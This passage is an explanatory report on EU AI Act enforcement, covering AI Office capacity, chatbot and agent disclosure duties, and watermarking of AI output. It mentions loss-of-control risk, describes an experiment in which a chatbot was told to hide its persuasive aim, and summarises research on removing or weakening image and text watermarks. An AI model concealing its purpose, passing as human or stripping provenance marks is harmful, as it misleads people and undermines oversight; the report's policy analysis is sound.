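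The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. He advises it on model testing and evaluation, as well as on innovation and AI adoption. ENISA can help with cyber risks, but the Office has to find help elsewhere for other risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone develop biological weapons. Christoph warns that independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

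### How many people would be enough

Estimates of the staff needed are hard to compare because they count different things. In December 2023, the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the Act, according to the European Business Review. A year later, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted 85 people in the AI Office, of whom about 30 worked on the Act, and argued that it needed more than 200.

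Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November open letter, recommends at least 160 people for the supervision of GPAI models alone by 2030. That compares with 38 people in the safety team today, or at most 72 in both enforcement teams, so the recommendation would mean between two and four times as many staff. The whole Office has 145 people, but that total covers more than GPAI supervision. Christoph, who cites the figure of 160, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at it.

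Whether 160 is reasonable depends on how much testing the Commission intends to do. Testing three new models a year from each of 12 developers, at two person-years per evaluation, would require 72 people for the tests alone. Others would have to read documents, answer complaints and prepare cases, which would bring the total fairly close to Pour Demain's figure. If the Commission instead tested only a few models of particular concern and otherwise relied on what providers reported, the 38 extra posts would make a considerable difference.

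### Early action or constructive dialogue

SaferAI and other organisations have pressed the Commission to choose its targets carefully and act soon. In July, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to focus on the most capable developers, perhaps starting with cyber risks, but not to neglect biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible incident had occurred.

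An office that can carry out only a handful of evaluations a year has a strong case for focusing on the most capable models. These are likely to pose the largest risks, and a company that sees a competitor under investigation may improve its own practices without being asked.

However, if the AI Office looks only at the best-known companies, it may miss a smaller developer with a capable model and poor security. The Commission could also lose in court if it acted before it had the evidence, and a defeat in its first case would also influence later enforcement. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate this legal risk, since it is uncertain whether the Act covers the tests.

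The six months Touzet had in mind end in early February 2027. By early December, the Commission had sent information requests but had not announced a formal evaluation, an order or a fine. Uuk (2026) noted in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

A Commission official told Soares that the Office wants to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. For a small team, this is a sensible start. The companies have the test results, engineers and computers, and in one meeting they may explain a problem that the Office would need months to find by itself. Dialogue also lets a company admit a weakness early, which it may be reluctant to do if it expects a fine.

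But a company can choose what it tells the Office in a dialogue, and a small staff has few ways to notice what the company leaves out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary answers were not enough. Dialogue therefore works best when companies believe that the Commission can and will run its own tests if their answers are poor. The Commission has not yet shown this by completing an evaluation.

### The concerns of European companies

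Parts of European industry fear that the rules will cost them more than they cost their larger competitors. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (October 2026), European entrepreneurs and scientists told EU leaders that Europe was competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. The first of their five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation".

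Their best argument is that compliance has fixed costs. A company with 50 employees may need the same documentation and legal advice as one with 50,000, but it has less money to pay for them. Uncertainty adds to the cost, because a small company cannot easily afford to rebuild a product if the Commission later interprets a rule differently.

This argument is weaker against supervising the most advanced models. Few European companies train models large enough to fall under the systemic-risk duties. Most European AI companies build products on another company's model, and they benefit if the Commission makes that company explain how the model works. A larger AI Office could also reduce the uncertainty by answering questions sooner.

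Industry is also divided. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained in July that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence".

### Pressure from the United States

The US government objects to the EU's digital rules more generally. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The US administration also opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

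Most of the largest model developers are American and the maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover, so Americans have some reason to see fines as a burden on their companies in particular. But the same rules apply to European and Asian developers, and an American company that meets its obligations pays no fine.

Virkkunen answers the argument about innovation by saying that sound regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. According to Uuk, she said this autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security. The fine against Google suggests that American objections do not stop the Commission from acting, though they could still influence what it does next. An agreement in which OpenAI or Anthropic promised better security would be easier to defend in Washington than a large fine, and it would need fewer staff.

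EU leaders hope the political situation has improved since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules for AI, but that it would take time. Trump is still president, so there is still a risk of retaliation against an EU fine.

### Checking what providers declare

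AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that the EU's main answer to doubts about the Act is that it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of very large fines or even bans. That threat is credible only if the Commission can find out when a company's assessment is wrong.

That is why the organisations behind the November open letter want independent checks. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organisations also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They argue that the measures they propose would benefit European companies.

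The amount of computing power a developer says it used to train a model is one claim that outsiders could check. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office could compare this with records from the data centre. If the records showed 10,000 chips running for 60 days, each carrying out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. The difference would not prove that the declaration was false, since the company might have used some of that time for unrelated experiments, but the Office could ask the company what the additional operations were for.

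Test results are harder to verify. The Office could repeat a sample of a developer's tests, but it would need the same model version, tools and number of attempts. It would also have to look for tests the developer should have run but did not, which takes more expertise than repeating existing ones.

Companies can object that such checks duplicate their own work and that giving more people access to a model's weights makes theft more likely. The second objection is serious, since the Commission itself is asking developers how they prevent theft. The Office could reduce the risk by running its tests on the developer's computers and requesting the weights only when it has no other way to answer its question. Duplication is harder to avoid, because a check has little value if only the supervised company carries it out. Spot checks would limit the duplication, and a team of 38 could manage them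 by repeating a few important tests at each leading developer instead of evaluating every model from scratch.

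## Chatbots and agents that must say they are AI

The chatbot notice in Article 50(1) affects far more companies than the rules for general-purpose AI models, because it covers nearly every chatbot, voice assistant and AI agent that people in the EU talk to. According to Recital 132, the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and judge how far to trust it.

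No code of practice covers this duty. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lets companies choose their own measures, taking the Article 50 guidelines into account. Most of the practical detail is therefore in the guidelines, where the Commission in several places asks for more than the Act's wording requires.

### Direct interaction with a person

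The duty applies when a provider intends an AI system to interact directly with natural persons (human beings, not companies or other machines).

An out-of-office email or a chat window that picks prewritten answers by fixed rules is not an AI system. A spam filter is an AI system, but it does not hold an exchange with anyone. In an exchange, the person and the system must be able to respond to each other. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange.

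The hardest condition to apply is that the AI system must interact directly with a person. Suppose a shop employee uses AI to draft an answer to a customer. If the employee reads, corrects and sends the draft, the customer is dealing with the employee, and no notice is necessary. But if a chatbot sends the answers itself, the customer is dealing with the chatbot, even if an employee is watching and can step in. The European Commission says that the "mere possibility" of human intervention should not be a way around the duty. Otherwise a company could avoid the notice by paying one person to watch thousands of conversations.

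Many helpdesks use both chatbots and employees. The notice must then cover each reply that AI generated, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent it. Customers should therefore be able to see when an employee takes over from the chatbot and when the chatbot resumes. The Commission does not say how thorough a person's review must be, but an employee who approves replies every few seconds is barely reviewing them.

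### A shop's helpdesk chatbot

A shop that subscribes to a software company's chatbot can leave the notice to that company, but it may take on the duty itself if it renames the chatbot "Emma" and presents it as its own. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to check whether modifying or rebranding someone else's system makes them a provider.

The notice must appear by the time the customer starts the conversation. The chatbot can introduce itself as AI in its first message, or the provider can put a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" next to the text box. CMS says the chatbot must also show an AI icon, but the Commission only suggests adding a lasting badge where the context and risks justify it. Because anyone can visit a shop's website, children, older people and people with disabilities must be able to understand the notice too.

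The Commission lists several kinds of notice that are not sufficient on their own:

- a statement that appears only in the terms and conditions, in documentation or behind a link;
- a watermark or other mark that only software can read;
- a vague name such as "assistant", or a human-like character that may mislead people;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

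*Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, suggested that a disclosure in the terms of service could be enough. The Commission rejected this because few users read the terms. Reed Smith thinks a statement that a service "may" use AI will probably not be enough either. That seems right, since such a statement doesn't tell customers whether they are talking to an AI.

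One prominent notice at the start is enough in most cases, but the Commission says reminders are likely to be necessary in situations such as complaints handling and financial, insurance, legal or health advice. A chatbot that tells a customer where a parcel is would therefore need only the first notice. If it then handles a complaint about a refund, its provider should probably have it repeat that it is AI.

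The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a customer asks or seems confused about it. If someone writes, "Thanks, Emma, I hope your shift ends soon," the chatbot should correct the misunderstanding. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, only "encouraged" providers to do this, but the final version says they "must." DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) says that a machine has to answer honestly when asked whether it is one.

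The new duty changed little for some companies. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its chatbot against Article 50(1) and found three disclosures already in place: a name resembling that of a well-known AI chatbot, an AI icon beside the chatbot, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes and telling users to check the results. The company only had to write down its assessment. The name and icon alone might not satisfy the Commission, but the opening message probably would if it makes clear that the user is talking to AI.

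This may also be why none of the providers of the best-known chatbots appears to have publicly announced a new notice for 2 August. In early September, OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, covered summaries of training data and the marking of generated content but did not mention a chatbot notice. A provider whose chatbot already identified itself had nothing to change or announce, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence of a breach.

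### A companion app

If a company sells an app in which a character called Leo chats with users every evening and remembers what they tell him about their lives, the company is the provider.

The app must tell each user that Leo is AI before or at the start of the first conversation, and again at the start of each later session. EU consumer law may require the company to say so earlier. Traders must disclose a product's essential characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract, and according to the Commission, being driven by AI may be one of those characteristics for a companion app. That requirement applies even where the AI Act doesn't require a notice because it is obvious that the user is interacting with AI.

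A single notice is unlikely to be enough for Leo. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users may become emotionally attached or dependent, are in distress, or risk addiction-like behaviour. It also expects "context-aware" disclosures, which respond to the conversation. If a user asks whether Leo missed her today, a truthful answer would have to include that Leo is an AI system.

The Commission sets no interval for the periodic reminders. A company could show one every hour, every fifty messages or only when the conversation becomes intimate, and defend any of these choices. It also has to avoid reminding people so often that they stop noticing, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". Reed Smith sees the same conflict between legal compliance and user experience under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A small developer can choose the timing that suits its app, but it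 will learn whether it chose well only when an authority looks at the app.

### An agent that books a table

Anna Novak asks an AI agent to book a table, and the agent telephones a restaurant. Under Article 50(1), the agent's provider must have designed it to tell the employee who answers that it is AI and on whose behalf it is calling. Novak and the restaurant have no obligations under Article 50(1).

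The agent could say, "Hello, this is an AI agent calling for Anna Novak." The Commission accepts a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant" as disclosure that the caller is an AI. "This is Anna Novak's assistant" would not be enough, because human assistants also book tables for people. A distinctive tone at the start of the call can help, particularly for people with impaired sight, but is not enough by itself.

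If the employee passes the phone to the manager, the agent should introduce itself again, because this is the manager's first interaction with it. The Commission also suggests spoken reminders in longer conversations, especially after an interruption. A two-minute booking would not normally need one.

The agent also has to identify itself to Novak at every new interaction and at important steps, such as when it asks her to authorise a deposit. It has to do the same when it relies on output from another AI system, for example if the restaurant's own AI took the booking.

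A provider cannot know in advance whether a person or a machine will answer a given number. The disclosure duty does not cover communication between machines if the output is not meant to reach a person. If a provider cannot reliably determine whom its agent will meet, the Commission expects it to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An agent that phones restaurants must therefore disclose this on every call. An agent that emails its request could put an AI label at the top of the message.

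The Act does not mention agents. William Fry's *Part 1*, a commentary on the May draft, argues that the Commission had in effect changed the threshold for disclosure from certainty that an agent will interact with a person to plausibility. That fairly describes the final version too. But requiring certainty would work badly, because an agent that waited for it would often finish the call before disclosing anything.

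The duty to name the person behind the agent is more open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and the May draft of the guidelines added nothing to that. The Commission added the naming duty in the final guidelines, explaining that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

A restaurant needs a name for the booking anyway, but some callers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tenant asking an advice line about a dispute with the landlord. The Commission provides no exception for them. California's 2018 bot law applies to the person who uses a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. The original proposal for the AI Act put the duty on providers instead, which *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence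 Act* (2021) describes as an advantage because nobody had to unmask the people who used a bot. The Commission has now given up part of that advantage. A court might well decide that Article 50(1) does not require an agent to name its user, but until then a provider takes less risk by following the guidelines.

An agent's statement about whom it represents may also be false. The Commission suggests that agents carry credentials that others can verify, for instance through the EU's planned digital identity wallets. Other computers could check these credentials, but a restaurant employee answering the phone has no practical way to do so.

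If the agent speaks with a synthetic voice, its provider must also mark the audio in a machine-readable way. If that voice resembles a real person's, the deepfake rules may also apply. Reed Smith notes that the Commission does not fully explain whether a single disclosure can satisfy both duties.

### When the interaction is obvious

No notice is needed if it is obvious that the other party is AI. An earlier version of the Act, which *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) quotes, referred only to the circumstances and context of use, without specifying to whom this had to be obvious. Under the final text, it must be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard resembles the "average consumer" in EU consumer law, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the two consistently.

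A provider that wants to rely on the exception must assess whether it applies and be able to demonstrate the result. The provider first identifies the system's likely users, including unintended users it could reasonably foresee. It then considers how well-informed and attentive an average member of that group is. The exception applies if such a person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI.

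A coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, because they know that its suggestions come from software. If its provider opened it to hobbyists and schoolchildren, the average user would be less experienced, and the provider could probably no longer rely on the exception.

The provider of a robotic cat that looks and behaves much like a real one must tell users that they are interacting with AI, because this may not be obvious to them. Visible mechanical parts would make it more obvious, while soft fur and lifelike movements make it less so. The likely users also include children and older people. The Commission does not say how the provider should inform them, but a clear label on the cat's collar and a spoken message when someone switches it on might be enough.

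| The Commission considers it obvious | The Commission does not consider it obvious |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant only for professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot open to customers |
| An internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI | A realistic avatar in virtual reality |
| A diagnostic tool only for trained health professionals | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
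| AI that only helps to operate a home appliance | |
| A character in a single-player game, if its nature is clear to all users | |

The Commission narrowed the exception over the summer, as the last example in the left column shows. The May version exempted AI characters in video games generally. The final version exempts them only in single-player games, presumably because players in an online game may mistake an AI character for another player.

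A separate exception covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a report of a stolen bicycle has to disclose that it is AI.

Barata Mir objects that the exception for cases where it is obvious that a person is interacting with AI is broad, and that it is a "dynamic standard", which changes with technology and people's understanding of AI. Whether a company is right to leave out the notice today could depend on how quickly its customers get used to chatbots. Barata Mir also thinks that some features, such as a very fast and comprehensive answer, reveal that the user is dealing with AI.

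The Commission answers that knowing chatbots exist is different from recognising one in a conversation. It adds that AI systems are becoming harder to tell from people, so experience does not necessarily make it more obvious to users that they are talking to one. A provider can also remove some of the clues that Barata Mir mentions, for instance by making a chatbot pause before it replies.

The Commission's interpretation makes the rule more predictable, mostly by narrowing the exception for interactions that are obviously with an AI. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and this would be less obvious to vulnerable people. The Act refers to an average person, so a provider could argue that the Commission has replaced that standard with the least experienced user. Few companies are likely to challenge this in court, because adding a one-sentence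 notice to a chat window costs much less than litigation.

### What disclosure does to persuasion, trust and attachment

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether people recognise a chatbot without a notice. They studied 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the duty began. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout. The third saw both, plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

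In every group, 98 to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. This supports Barata Mir's side of the argument, at least for typed conversations with a polished and well-informed chatbot. But the participants had signed up for online studies and may be more familiar with AI than the general public. The result is also weak evidence about telephone calls, where a synthetic voice may be much harder to recognise. Researchers in the EU could test this without giving people a notice, because the Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research.

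The AI label made almost no difference to how far the chatbot changed people's opinions:

| Disclosure | Participants | Average change in opinion (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

After adjusting for differences between the policy issues, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of the second group recalled it. The label also did not noticeably change how warmly they felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation, the study's closest measures of trust.

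Disclosing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. It reduced the change in opinion by 6.8 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with the label alone. Participants also argued back more, rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to two earlier experiments with similar results. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to AI or to a human. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

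These experiments suggest that a notice under Article 50(1) prevents people from mistaking an AI for a human but does little to protect them from its influence. A shop's chatbot can say it is AI and still steer customers towards the most expensive product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of purpose, modelled on the EU's 2024 rules for political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor. The Commission's demand that agents say on whose behalf they act is a small step in that direction. In practice, disclosing a chatbot's purpose might have a weaker effect than in the experiment, because few companies would have to admit that they had told their chatbot to hide its aim. People may also get used to such disclosures, and a company could describe its purpose misleadingly.

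There is less evidence on attachment, and none of the available studies compares companion users who receive reminders with users who don't. The studies do suggest that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users described AI as a companion and gave the conversations emotional significance despite knowing that they were artificial. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) records 25 cases in which emotional dependence on AI occurred alongside harm to the user, most often growing dependency (11 cases) or negative feelings (10). One participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to.

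For that person, a reminder that the companion is AI would have added no information and might have made the sadness worse. A developer who takes the Commission's concern about distress seriously would have to consider a reminder's wording and timing as well as its frequency. The reminder might, for example, also suggest calling a friend or a helpline.

The risk of dependence may also differ between users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks after the trial the word games were more habit-forming. But participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and participants who saw it that way reported larger effects on their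 dealings with other people. Reminders might help this group if they made the chatbot seem less human, but the trial did not test that.

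## Machine-readable marking of an AI-generated image and text

A travel agency is preparing a web page about the Atlantic coast. An employee asks an image generator for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm and asks a chatbot for a paragraph of about 150 words on the history of lighthouses. The agency publishes both. A reader takes a screenshot of the picture and pastes the paragraph into an email to a friend.

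Article 50(2) requires the providers of the image generator and the chatbot to mark the image and text so that software can still recognise them as AI-generated when they reach the friend. The agency does not have to add these marks, and its readers will not normally notice them.

### Marking, detection and the four requirements

The European Commission treats marking AI-generated output and making it detectable as separate duties under Article 50(2), so a provider that watermarks its output but gives nobody a way to detect the watermark breaks the rule.

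The technical solution must also meet four requirements. For the lighthouse picture, they mean roughly this:

- Effective: a person who checks the picture can find out that AI made it.
- Reliable: the detector recognises the unaltered picture and does not mistake ordinary photographs for AI output.
- Robust: the detector still works after common changes, such as cropping, and after deliberate attempts to deceive it.
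- Interoperable: marks and detectors work across the systems of different providers.

Providers have to meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission considers feasibility objective, so a start-up cannot use its small team as an excuse if a suitable technique is available. It may, however, argue that the cost is out of proportion to a marginal benefit. Providers do not have to use methods that are still experimental, but they must update their marks as the technology improves.

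The provider of an AI system may use marks supplied by a model developer or a specialised company, but the provider is still responsible if those marks are inadequate.

### Content that needs no mark

The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of output:

- source code, including the comments that programmers write in it;
- very short output, such as single words, image captions and small icons;
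- messages that only other machines will process;
- output in closed industrial or business use, under strict conditions;
- scenes that a game or virtual-reality application generates and shows immediately without storing them, if marking is not feasible and users know that AI is at work.

A company must meet three conditions to qualify for the exclusion for industrial and business use. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited and predefined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and safeguards must keep it inside the company. A wind turbine manufacturer could therefore leave maintenance instructions for its own technicians unmarked, but not instructions that it sends to customers.

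The Act exempts AI from the marking duty if it only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (16 July 2026) points out that the Transparency Code does not define exactly where editing ends. The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, give examples. If the agency had started with a real photograph, it could have used AI to crop it slightly, sharpen it or colourise it without triggering the duty. Removing a ship in distress would change the picture's meaning, so the provider of the editing tool would have to mark the result.

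An AI-generated summary must be marked, but a grammar correction or translation need not be. The exemption for translation is generous, because the AI chooses every word of the new text, but the Commission seems to care more about who supplied the meaning.

### Signed metadata on the picture

The image generator can attach a record to the picture file. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and the records are called content credentials. The generator makes one in three steps:

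1. It writes a short statement that AI generated the picture, with the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if the image data change.
3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key that belongs to the provider.

To read the credential, a browser or checking tool recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and then verifies the signature with the provider's public certificate. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid credential in the provider's name, so false positives are very unlikely.

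IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Transparency Code's criteria for signed metadata, although the Code does not name it. The signed metadata need not record the image's whole history, and the Commission says that providers should not process information about the person who created the content for this purpose.

The credential survives if the agency copies the file unchanged. The reader's screenshot is a new file with the same picture but no credential. A website may also discard metadata when it compresses pictures. If the agency crops the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software can add a second signed record that refers to the first. Other software may delete the credential or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches, in which case a checking tool will report the credential as invalid.

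A valid credential is strong evidence that AI made the picture, but readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one, because the picture could be a photograph or an AI image whose metadata was removed by a website.

### A watermark in the pixels

The generator can also hide a mark in the picture itself. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997) described an influential early method in *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia*. They spread a weak signal across many parts of a picture so that no single part looked different.

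In a simplified example, the lighthouse picture has a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. The generator uses a secret random pattern to make half of them one level brighter and the other half one level darker. Nobody would see the difference. The detector has the pattern, so it can compare the average brightness of the two halves.

In an unmarked picture, half the difference between the two averages should be close to 0. If brightness typically varies by 20 levels from pixel to pixel, the random error is about 20/√1,000,000, or 0.02. In the marked picture the result is about 1, fifty times the error. If the reader crops the picture to a corner of 10,000 pixels, the error rises to 0.2, and the mark is still five times as large. With 1,600 pixels the error is 0.5, and detection is no longer reliable.

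Cropping, resizing and rotation also move the pixels, so a simple detector would look for the pattern in the wrong places. Newer systems use neural networks trained to find the mark after these changes. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) cropped generated pictures to a tenth of their area and still identified more than 90% of them, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

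These watermarks are already widely used. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. OpenAI also uses SynthID for its images, according to *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026).

The reader's screenshot would probably still carry such a watermark, but a determined person can often remove it. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant watermarks they tested to at most 43%. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), who won a research competition on watermark removal, reported removing the watermarks from 95.7% of the pictures with very little loss of quality. Watermarks are therefore useful for tracking a picture through ordinary sharing, but much less useful against a skilled fraudster.

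### Fingerprints and logs

Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged. The provider calculates a compact description of the picture's main visual features and stores it in a database. To check a picture later, the provider calculates its description and looks for a close match. Unlike the hash in a content credential, this kind of fingerprint changes only slightly when someone compresses or lightly edits the picture, so it can identify a copy that has lost its metadata.

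Logging suits text better. The provider records the chatbot's outputs and compares a suspect paragraph with them. An exact copy is easy to find, but an edited one requires a search for similar passages. A short, ordinary sentence may also match by coincidence.

Both methods depend on the provider's database, and a log of everything a chatbot has written can contain a lot of private information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the final text of the Transparency Code, makes both methods optional, and signatories cannot rely on them alone. A signatory that uses them must limit them to output, delete logs that are no longer necessary and give users control over what it stores.

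### A watermark in the choice of words

The chatbot's paragraph can carry a statistical pattern, although it has no pixels and plain text cannot carry metadata. A language model writes one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would fit. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) showed how to use these choices to create the pattern. The example below treats each token as a word.

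Before the model generates each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide all possible words randomly into two groups, for instance half "green" and half "red". It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Suppose "strong" and "solid" are equally likely and only "solid" is green. If the software multiplies the weight of green words by 1.86, the model will produce "solid" 65% of the time. If a red word has a 99% probability, the same change raises the chance of a green alternative only from 1% to 1.8%, so the mark rarely changes a name or a date.

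To check the paragraph, a detector uses the same key to reconstruct the groups and counts the green words. In text without the watermark, about half should be green. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here g is the number of green words and T is the total number of words. The denominator is the standard deviation of g, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the count expected by chance. If 130 of 200 words are green, the count expected by chance is 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and z is about 4.2. If 13 of 20 words are green, the share is the same, but z is only about 1.3.

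| Text to check | Green words | z | Unmarked texts that would score this high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 200 words | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| A 20-word extract | 13 | 1.3 | About 1 in 8 |
| The 200 words after someone replaces half of them | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| A 1,000-word article that contains the original 200 words | 530 | 1.9 | About 1 in 30 |

The last two rows assume that half of the words people added are green by chance. Rewriting can weaken the mark further, because a word's colour depends on the words before it. A detector can look for a marked passage in a long article by testing each part separately, but each extra test raises the chance of a false positive.

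Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), an interactive guide, marks eight of the 55 words in a sample paragraph as places where a similar word would have worked. In its illustration, seven of the eight match the key in watermarked text, compared with four in ordinary text. Ordinary text would have at least seven matches about one time in 28, so one short paragraph is weak evidence even when the watermark works as intended.

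*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for marking text. The model generates several candidate words, and a knockout tournament based on secret random scores selects one. The detector later checks whether the words in a text have unusually high scores. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

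### False positives, rewriting and edited drafts

A detector needs a threshold, and any threshold has drawbacks. At z = 4, it wrongly flags about one in 32,000 unmarked texts. That rate is low for checking one suspicious article, but a platform that checked ten million human-written posts would still flag about 300 by mistake. At z = 2, it would flag about 230,000.

A high threshold also misses more marked text. If each word has a 65% chance of being green, about four in ten marked texts of 200 words would fall below z = 4 by chance. At 400 words, only about one in fifty would. These figures are idealized, because real text contains many words that the model can't easily change.

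Experiments confirm that detection depends on the length of the text. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to rewrite watermarked text thoroughly. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* that rewording or translating text could make Google's watermark much harder to detect.

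Anthropic acknowledges similar limits in its own watermark, which survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. The lighthouse paragraph is a borderline case because it is short and contains names and dates. The friend could paste it from the email into a detector without losing the mark, but the detector might not find enough of a pattern.

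A correct detection result can still mislead people. If the agency's employee writes the paragraph in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, the detector would correctly identify the English words as Claude's, but a suspicious client might wrongly conclude that nobody at the agency had written the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases could acquire an AI mark when communications teams use Claude merely to tidy, format or translate them.

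Article 50(2) does not require a mark on such a translation. Anthropic may add one anyway, since a chatbot cannot easily turn its watermark on or off based on each request's legal category. Under the Transparency Code, providers may show how much of a text their system generated, which would help with mixed documents. For a translation, a statement that Claude was involved in producing the text would be more useful.

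### The dispute over marking text

Some critics think text is poorly suited to watermarking. The mark is unreliable in short passages, people can weaken it by accident, and a false positive could harm a student or job applicant. Users also complained that a watermark must make writing worse because it interferes with the choice of words.

The evidence that watermarks reduce text quality is weak. Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark and found no significant difference in users' ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva, who led the drafting of the Code's provider section, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, she and her colleagues set the limit at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

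An authority investigating thousands of long, nearly identical articles can combine many pieces of evidence, and a watermark would help it find their source. A teacher with one 250-word essay has much less evidence. This difference is the stronger argument for marking long text and for treating a single result as a clue, never as proof of misconduct.

Detectors that look for typical features of AI writing, rather than a mark, are not a good substitute for marking. The Code treats this "forensic" detection as too immature to meet the requirements of Article 50(2). Signatories may offer it as an extra and may show its results only to verified experts.

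### What signatories of the Transparency Code must do

The Code's provider section starts from the view that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore combine techniques:

| Output | Required marks |
|---|---|
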